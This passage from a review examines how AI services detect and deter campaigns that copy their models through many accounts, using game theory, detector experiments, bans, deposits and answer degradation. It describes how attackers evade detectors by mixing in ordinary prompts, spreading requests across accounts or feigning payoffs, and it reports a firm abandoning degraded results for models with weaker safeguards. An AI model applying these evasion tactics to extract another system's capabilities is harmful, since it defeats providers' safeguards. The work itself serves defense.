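When the attacker sent prompts from a standard set of mathematics problems, the three main detectors caught it in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the development data, detectors that judged each account separately caught almost nothing. When half of the attacker's requests were ordinary prompts, the best detector still caught 50% to 96% and the other two caught none. None of the three caught the least detectable campaign more than 4% of the time.

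These rates are too optimistic for a large service. The attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts in the main tests, but an attacker with 50 accounts among 100,000 would control only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. The detectors also can't distinguish copying from other coordinated work. In the development data, honest users who ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts triggered an alarm in about 80% of weeks.

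#### The price of staying hidden

To measure how much evasion reduced the attacker's gain, Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and tested it on school mathematics problems. After 3,000 requests, the easily detected campaign had raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that avoided every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. Using ordinary prompts for half of all requests reduced the gain by 24% to 48%, because those prompts did not improve the model.

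A ban doesn't erase the answers an attacker has already collected. The easily detected campaign usually triggered its first alarm after one week, and by then the model had gained 8.8 points, twice as much as the best hidden campaign gained from 3,000 requests. A weekly check may therefore be too slow to make hiding worthwhile. If a ban did take away everything the attacker had gained, an attacker with very cheap accounts would accept the 58% loss from hiding only if an open campaign had more than a 58% chance of being caught.

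The disadvantage of hiding also depended on what the model being trained could already do. A model that already had the mathematical skill needed only about 100 examples to learn the answer format, and ordinary-looking prompts worked as well as any. The 42% figure comes from one very small model and one subject, and the differences for the hidden campaigns were at most 18 correct answers out of 400.

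Relays are the hardest case for this kind of monitor because their requests come from real users. If a relay's traffic matches that of ordinary customers, the first limit applies and no test of the requests alone can detect the relay. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so it is unknown whether real relays' traffic matches that of ordinary customers so closely.

### A game about banning accounts

Even with a good detector, the defender must decide whether to ban an account. *An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service* (Sun, Alpcan and colleagues, 2023) models this decision as a game. The attacker starts with a fixed stock of accounts and uses them to search for inputs that fool an image classifier. At each stage, the attacker assigns each account one of five attack patterns or normal behaviour. A detector then flags suspicious-looking accounts, with some errors, and the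 defender chooses which to ban. The game ends when the attacker has no accounts left or reaches the last stage.

The researchers built a small cloud service to measure how often the detector missed each pattern or raised a false alarm, and used these error rates in the game. They then approximated a Nash equilibrium, so the defender doesn't commit to a banning rule that the attacker can observe before acting.

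Across the five patterns, the attacker lost a total of 6,152 accounts against this defence. It lost 1,020 against an earlier detector that looks for similar requests, and about 4,250 against each of two detectors designed for denial-of-service attacks. Compared with the earlier detector, this defence would cost the attacker about $510 more if accounts cost 10 cents each, and about $103,000 more if they cost $20 each.

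The comparison doesn't show how much the game contributed, because the defence also used a new detector, which monitored processor use, memory and network traffic. The researchers did not test that detector with a simpler banning rule. They also did not report how many honest accounts the defence banned, and a defender could ban more attackers simply by banning more accounts overall.

In the earlier example of a service with a million users, the 0.1% setting flagged about 70 attackers and 1,000 honest users. Banning them all would make sense only if banning one attacker prevented more than about 14 times the harm caused by one mistaken ban. It may not prevent that much if attackers can return by buying a new account for 10 cents.

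### Fees, deposits and linked accounts

A service can make bans more expensive by taking a deposit that the user loses if banned, or make accounts more expensive with an identity check. The table shows both measures applied to the illustrative campaign above, with accounts at $1.

| Policy | Accounts in use | Bans in the month | Attacker's cost for accounts and lost deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans only | 173 | 173 | $346 |
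| $10 deposit | 574 | 52 | $1,149 |
| Identity check that costs $10 to pass | 173 | 173 | $3,811 |

The deposit leads the attacker to spread its requests over more accounts, just as a higher penalty led it to buy more cover requests. The identity check costs the attacker more than three times as much because it also has to pay for each account it uses to hide. But the check is harder on honest users, because all of them have to pass it, while only those the service bans by mistake lose a deposit.

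Charging more per request works best against campaigns that use each account heavily. The February campaigns averaged about 670 requests per account, so an extra tenth of a cent per request would have cost them about 67 cents more per account. For the Moonshot relay, with 56 requests per account, the same increase would have cost less than 6 cents.

Raising the official price may not raise what an attacker pays, because the attacker can buy access from a reseller or use a stolen card. ChinaTalk found resold access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, resellers can charge so little partly because they use stolen credentials, substitute other models and sell customers' conversations as training data.

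Linking accounts removes the benefit of splitting requests among them. If each flag in the illustrative campaign let the service close a tenth of the attacker's active accounts, doubling the number of accounts would still halve the number of flags, but each flag would close twice as many accounts. The attacker would lose about 3,000 accounts in the month however it split its requests, compared with 173 before. Anthropic follows this approach when it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one at a time.

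Linking accounts through payments or network addresses can also make request monitoring much more effective. When Khilar gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the whole group. Khilar assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold, so results on a real service would probably be worse.

A provider can also test whether accounts are linked by slowing a suspicious group at random times and watching whether its work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulations, this test took twelve weeks and caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams with backup accounts.

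### Degrading answers instead of banning

A service can keep a suspicious account open but give it answers that are less useful for copying. According to ExecutiveGov, the September advisory recommended subtly altering the answers to suspected copying requests. Anthropic does something similar for all users by returning a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers models that return a numerical score for each possible answer. Copying a model works better with these scores than with the final answer alone. Caliber adds random noise to the scores that flagged accounts receive and leaves other users' scores unchanged. The provider chooses how accurate the noisy answers should be, and the method calculates how much noise to add. Across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average error in reaching the chosen accuracy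 was 0.6% to 1.4% when the researchers fitted the method to each model.

An attacker can reduce the noise by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging the answers. If the noise in each answer is independent, cutting its variance to a quarter takes at least four requests, which quadruples the request cost *c* for that question. Degrading answers can therefore act like a higher price for flagged accounts only. Wang and colleagues stress that this bound applies to recovering one answer. Training combines information from many different questions, so copying the whole model may cost less than the bound suggests.

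A mistaken flag now gives an honest user worse answers instead of no service, so the provider can set a lower threshold. In the earlier example, loosening the detector from a 0.1% to a 1% false positive rate was worthwhile only if a missed attacker did more harm than 450 false alarms. If each of those false alarms meant a ban, and worse answers do a tenth as much harm to an honest user as a ban and prevent half as much harm from an attacker, loosening the detector is worthwhile only if a missed attacker does more harm than 90 mistaken bans.

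Degrading results also lowers the attacker's gain *g*, and buying a cheap new account doesn't restore it if the service soon flags that account too. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another US company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees judged to be weaker. As with the payment fraud described earlier, the attacker went elsewhere after one service's defenses worked.

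An attacker will notice a ban right away but may keep paying for degraded answers for some time before noticing. Degrading answers secretly is also a problem for honest users, who can appeal against a ban but may never learn why their answers got worse. Months of slightly worse answers can be worse for them than a mistaken ban that the service reverses in a day.

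## When the defender misjudges the attacker

The equilibrium calculations assume that the defender knows the gain *g* and the costs *c* and *d*. They also assume that the attacker's behaviour reflects its true payoffs, and that the attacker sees the detector and finds the best response to it. A real service could be wrong about any of these assumptions.

### Wrong prices

Suppose the prices are the original ones (*g* = $10, *c* = $1 and *d* = $20), but the defender believes a flag costs the attacker $40, perhaps because it looked up the retail price of an account and the attacker buys in bulk. The defender then sets the detection probability at 0.18, but deterring the attacker requires 0.30. The attacker makes $3.60 per request, or $20 over the life of an account that lasts until its first flag.

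A defender who underestimates *d* makes the detector too strict. The table uses the earlier one-parameter detector, whose false alarms cost the defender $25 × *s*² at sensitivity *s*. The true detection cost is $20 in every row.

| Detection cost the defender believes | Sensitivity it chooses | Attacker's response | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.537 | no attack | $7.20 |
| $20 | 0.321 | no attack | $2.58 |
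| $40 | 0.182 | full boldness | $9.01 |

Underestimating *d* can also let attacks through. If false alarms cost $35 × *s*², the defender who believes *d* is $10 decides that deterrence is too expensive and lowers the sensitivity to 0.14. It then loses $9.29, although it could have stopped the attacks for about $3.60.

Errors in the gain matter about as much as errors in *d*. If the defender believes that *g* is $5 when it is actually $10, the calculated threshold is 0.16. If the defender believes that *c* is $2 when it is actually $1, the threshold is 0.27, which is much closer to the correct value. *c* is usually the easiest of the three to estimate because the service sets the official price of a request, while *g* and *d* depend on markets that the defender doesn't control.

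### Planning for several types

A defender who can't settle on one set of payoffs for the attacker can plan for several attacker types. If the defender commits first, this is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gave an exact algorithm for solving such games, and *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2011) replaced the list of types with a continuous distribution over payoffs.

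When attackers differ, planning for the average one can give the wrong threshold. If a flag costs half the attackers $20 and the other half $40, the average cost is $30, which gives a threshold of 0.225. That threshold deters only the $40 half, whom 0.18 would also deter. The defender should instead choose between 0.18 and 0.30, using 0.30 if deterring the $20 half is worth the extra false alarms.

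*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of Bayesian approaches, drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and beliefs. The defender instead forecasts the attack by analysing the attacker's problem under uncertainty about those payoffs and beliefs. The forecast still depends on the defender's initial beliefs, so it will mislead the defender if those beliefs rule out the actual attacker.

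### Learning the payoffs from attacks

The defender could instead start with a guess and adjust the detector as attacks arrive. Researchers judge such methods by regret, which is how much more the defender loses over *T* rounds than it would have lost by using the best commitment throughout. If regret grows in proportion to √*T*, a hundred times as many rounds increase regret only tenfold, so the average loss per round from not knowing the attacker shrinks towards zero.

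Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, achieve √*T* regret even when the number of attackers, their types and how many targets each one strikes change arbitrarily from round to round. They also prove that no method can improve on √*T* in general. Their defender sees only the combined result of each round's attacks, but it knows every attacker type's payoffs from the start, so it only has to learn who is attacking and how intensely.

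Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, assume the leader lacks that knowledge. If the leader sees only what the follower does, its regret can grow exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. For 32-bit numbers, the bound is on the order of 2⁶⁴. In the proof, the only good commitments lie in one of a vast number of small regions, and the leader gets identical feedback everywhere else, so the leader has to search region by region. If the leader also learns the follower's type after each round, regret of about √*T* is possible again. The method repeatedly discards the commitments that look worst and halves the error allowed among the rest.

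Choosing a single detection probability is easier than this worst case, because raising *p* never makes an attack more attractive. Against one truthful attacker, the defender could try 0.5, then 0.75 if the attack continues or 0.25 if it stops, and keep halving the range to locate the threshold to within 0.01 after seven trials. But the defender has less information than the leader Bollini and colleagues study, who sees every response. A service sees only the attacks that it flags or that victims report, so it can mistake better-hidden attacks for deterrence.

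### An attacker who pretends

A defender who learns from attacks gives the attacker a reason to mislead it. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows this with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if the attacker successfully strikes either target. The attacker gains 3 from striking A or 1 from striking B if the target is unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. Against a truthful attacker, the defender guards A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. The attacker strikes A, and on average gains 0.75 while the defender loses 0.25.

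Now the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly between them. The attacker still strikes A, but gains 1.5, and the defender's loss doubles to 0.5.

An attacker that can imitate any type can lead the defender to play its maximin strategy, the one that gives the defender the best result against the worst possible attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that this is always one of the attacker's best deceptions. The defender could have calculated its maximin strategy without knowing anything about the attacker, so it has learned nothing useful.

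The same trick works on the one-parameter detector. An attacker whose true costs are $1 per request and $20 per flag earns nothing at a sensitivity of 0.321. Suppose that during the learning period it acts as if requests and flags were free, by sending requests of full boldness at every sensitivity up to 0.5. Against an attacker with no costs, the defender's best sensitivity is 0.2, which is also its maximin strategy. Once the defender settles there, the attacker makes $3 per request and the defender loses $9 instead of $2.58. The attacker no longer needs to pretend, because full boldness is its true best response at 0.2.

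The two prices make this lie expensive to maintain. The attacker loses an average of 63 cents on each bold request at a sensitivity of 0.321, and $6 at 0.5. Gan and colleagues leave out such costs because they expect the learning period to be short compared with the period after it. A defender could make lying more expensive by testing strict settings for longer, but its honest users would face more false alarms in the meantime. The attacker also needs to be large enough to affect what the defender learns. An operator running thousands of accounts may find the lie worthwhile, but a small fraudster would pay for it alone and share the benefit with every other attacker.

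#### Committing to a policy

Gan and colleagues' remedy is for the defender to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the guard example, it could announce that if the attacker seems to value the two targets equally, it will guard A 50% of the time and B 49% of the time. An attacker who really valued them equally would strike B, so an attacker pretending to do so must also strike B. It then gains about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by being truthful.

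A fast algorithm finds the best such policy for a finite list of attacker types. A policy's score is the smallest share, across those types, that the defender keeps of the payoff it would get if the attacker were truthful. The resulting policy always makes honesty the attacker's best choice. In randomly generated games, it did only slightly better than ignoring manipulation. The gap became wide when the games included a type whose gains exactly matched the defender's losses, because every other type then wanted to imitate it. That case deserves attention because a thief whose gain equals the victim's loss is a natural type to include.

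The method assumes that the attacker keeps its false identity forever, and it relies on the structure of security games. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) finds that the leader can reduce its losses from imitation in general Stackelberg games too, but that computing the best policy is intractable.

Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, are more optimistic about learning from an attacker who plans ahead. In randomly generated games, the chance that learning can raise a leader's average payoff approaches 100% as the number of follower types grows, provided that the leader knows the probabilities of the types and commits to a plan for all the rounds. They prove that pricing is an exception. Earlier work had shown that a seller can't profit from what it learns about a patient, strategic buyer, because the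 buyer will refuse good offers to keep later prices low. Learning also generally doesn't help a leader who wants the best guarantee against the worst type.

The harm from pretending also depends on how much of it the attacker can do. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader whose regret grows as √*T* against a follower who considers only the current round, but may grow in proportion to *T* against one who plans ahead. To examine the cases in between, the paper limits the follower's manipulation with a budget. In a detection game, the attacker's costs per request and per flag would help set that budget.

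### An attacker who makes mistakes

An attacker may misjudge the odds, and quantal response is a common way to model such mistakes. The attacker chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(*λ* × expected profit),

where *λ* measures how reliably it picks the better option. At *λ* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *λ* grows its choice approaches the exact best response.

The next table applies this to an attacker who chooses between sending one request and staying away, at the original prices of $10, $1 and $20.

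| Detection probability | Expected profit | Chance of attack, *λ* = 1 | Chance of attack, *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.32 | −$0.60 | 35% | 5% |
| 0.35 | −$1.50 | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | −$3.00 | 5% | almost 0% |

When *λ* is 5, a detection probability of 0.32 is nearly enough. When *λ* is 1, the defender needs 0.40 for the same effect.

Laboratory games support planning for such errors. Pita et al. (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 security games with different amounts of information about the defender's strategy. The defender earned significantly more with a model that allowed for mistakes and for anchoring, the tendency to start by assuming that all options are equally likely. The defender can also make errors. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* shows that earlier strategies perform poorly when the defender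 carries them out imperfectly or the attacker observes them imperfectly.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, tested whether planning for quantal response protects a defender who has the wrong model of the attacker. Their defender places decoys on a computer network, and the attacker picks a machine to strike. They varied both the defender's assumed *λ* and the attacker's true *λ*, using two networks and two versions of a vulnerability scoring system. The quantal plan beat the strong Stackelberg plan in all 144 combinations.

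The advantage came from ties. In one network, the Stackelberg plan left the attacker indifferent between five machines and assumed that it would strike the one that hurt the defender least. A quantal attacker divides its strikes equally among the five, so the Stackelberg plan overstates the defender's payoff by

(payoff from the best tied response) − (average payoff from all tied responses).

In that network the difference was only about half a point on a loss of 77, because strikes on the five machines did similar harm. With the other version of the scoring system, the difference was about 17 points. A detector set exactly at the deterrence level has the same problem, a form of the instability described earlier. If the attacker in the one-parameter example attacks half the time, the defender loses about $2.30 more than planned.

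Rahman and colleagues then fixed one quantal plan and tested it against 18 attackers, many of whom did not follow quantal response. It did better against 12, about equally well against two, and slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against four, who usually or always chose a single best response. Planning for an imperfect attacker therefore protects the defender when several responses look equally good to the attacker but harm the defender by different amounts. The defender does slightly worse with such a plan if the attacker almost always picks the response the defender was counting on.

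The gains of 46% to 175% in the paper's summary come from a separate set of tests with rebuilt payoffs. In the larger network under the newer scoring system, the quantal plan's advantage was 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1% of the loss. All the games used the same eight vulnerabilities, and the attacker had no chance to learn from experience.

### Publishing the detector or hiding it

*On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024) finds that a rational defender would hide as much as possible about its system, which seems to contradict the case for commitment. The researchers solved a game between an attacker and a defender using 300 data points on the accuracy, robustness and computing costs of image classifiers under several kinds of attack. The attacker knew everything about the classifier, part of it, or almost nothing. The paper extends a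 game from *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021), which included costs for both the attacker and the defender.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different information. Committing to a random mix reveals how likely the defender is to catch each kind of attack, while publishing a classifier's parameters also lets the attacker search for an evasion on its own computer. That search involves no requests and no flags, so neither *c* nor *d* would discourage it.

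A defender may do better by hiding even the odds that each target is guarded. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues describe a police station that covers three districts with one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. An attacker gains 12 from striking either of the first two districts when it is unguarded and 2 from striking the third, and the police lose the same amounts. If the police reveal how many patrols they have, they lose 6 on average with one patrol and 1.5 with two. If they always hide the second patrol, the attacker can't tell which kind of day it is and strikes one of the first two districts. The police then lose nothing on days with two patrols, because they guard both of those districts, and still lose 6 on average on days with one.

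Guo and colleagues then change one payoff, so that the police gain 8 from stopping an attack in the third district. On days with two patrols, the police now do better by revealing both, because the attacker goes to the third district and the police gain 0.5 on average. Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, secrecy about resources is always at least as good for the defender as commitment. Commitment becomes more attractive as the game moves further from zero-sum. The game is not zero-sum when a service's bans cost attackers money but earn the service nothing, which favours telling attackers about the bans.

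Secrecy can also prevent deterrence. Suppose the detection probability is 0.35 but the attacker believes it is 0.20. The attacker expects to make $3 per request, so it attacks. It loses an average of $1.50 per request, but 65% of its requests still get through and harm the defender. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study a related problem in settings such as credit scoring, where people adjust their applications to a rule they can't see. They define the price of opacity as the extra prediction error from hiding the rule, and give a condition under which it is positive, which means publishing the rule is more accurate.

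A defender with a weak detector would prefer attackers to overestimate it. If the true probability of detection is 0.10 and the attacker believes it is 0.35, secrecy deters the attacker without adding false alarms. The deterrence may not last, because an attacker who tries ten requests is flagged once on average and makes $60. Secrecy lasts longer when testing is expensive, as it is against a strict detector with a high penalty. But a defender with such a detector gains the least from secrecy, since the true probability would deter the attacker anyway.

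A service can also reveal only partial information about its classifier. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the service announces a set of possible classifiers and privately chooses which to use. Training selects the classifier and the announced set together, because the set affects how people respond.

An announcement works only if attackers believe it. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that commitment usually rests on reputation, since a defender who randomizes with the same probabilities every day becomes known for them. The paper also covers defenders whose actions are only partly observable, which fits a service whose bans are visible but whose silent monitoring is not. If the defender can't tell whether attackers observe its strategy, it can include that uncertainty in the game, as *Solving stackelberg games with uncertain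 observability* does.

For most detectors, the best policy is probably to publish the penalties and, if the detector is strong enough to deter attacks, the approximate chance of being caught. The parameters and the individual random draws should stay secret.

### The 2024 review and the modellers' answers

In *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, Collins, Xu and Brown (2024) reviewed 80 technical papers to find out why organisations seldom use game theory to defend their computers. They asked how well each model matched real attacks and whether a practitioner could carry out its solution. They concluded that all the approaches give at least partial guidance.

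The most serious criticism from Collins and colleagues is that calculating an equilibrium normally requires knowing the attacker's capabilities and preferences, while real defenders often don't know who the attacker is or what it wants. A model that needs precise figures can't produce a result without them, and its results will be poor if the defender guesses. Collins and colleagues also object that papers on intrusion detection typically solve for one fixed set of parameters and don't explain how to update them as conditions change.

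*From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) similarly criticizes games of deception on computer networks because their payoffs are often arbitrary constants with no link to vulnerability scores or financial losses.

Modellers have responded mainly with new models, including the Bayesian games, learning methods and quantal response described above. Some of this work is older than the review, so the criticism is mainly that most applied papers don't use these tools. The tools also solve only part of the problem. A Bayesian defender still needs plausible attacker types, and Chen and colleagues' learning method still needs each type's payoffs. Bollini and colleagues' method doesn't need those payoffs, but the defender must find out who was responsible for each attack.

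Collins and colleagues recommend building models on data that defenders already have, such as noisy alarms, and on standard measures such as vulnerability scores. Rahman and colleagues use real vulnerability scores, but they chose the costs of attacking and of placing decoys themselves. These scores rate how serious a flaw is and how easy it is to exploit, but they don't include what an attacker pays for requests or replacement accounts. For a detector, the daily prices of phone confirmations and black-market accounts are a better source for *d*, and the defender can recalculate the deterrence threshold whenever those prices change.
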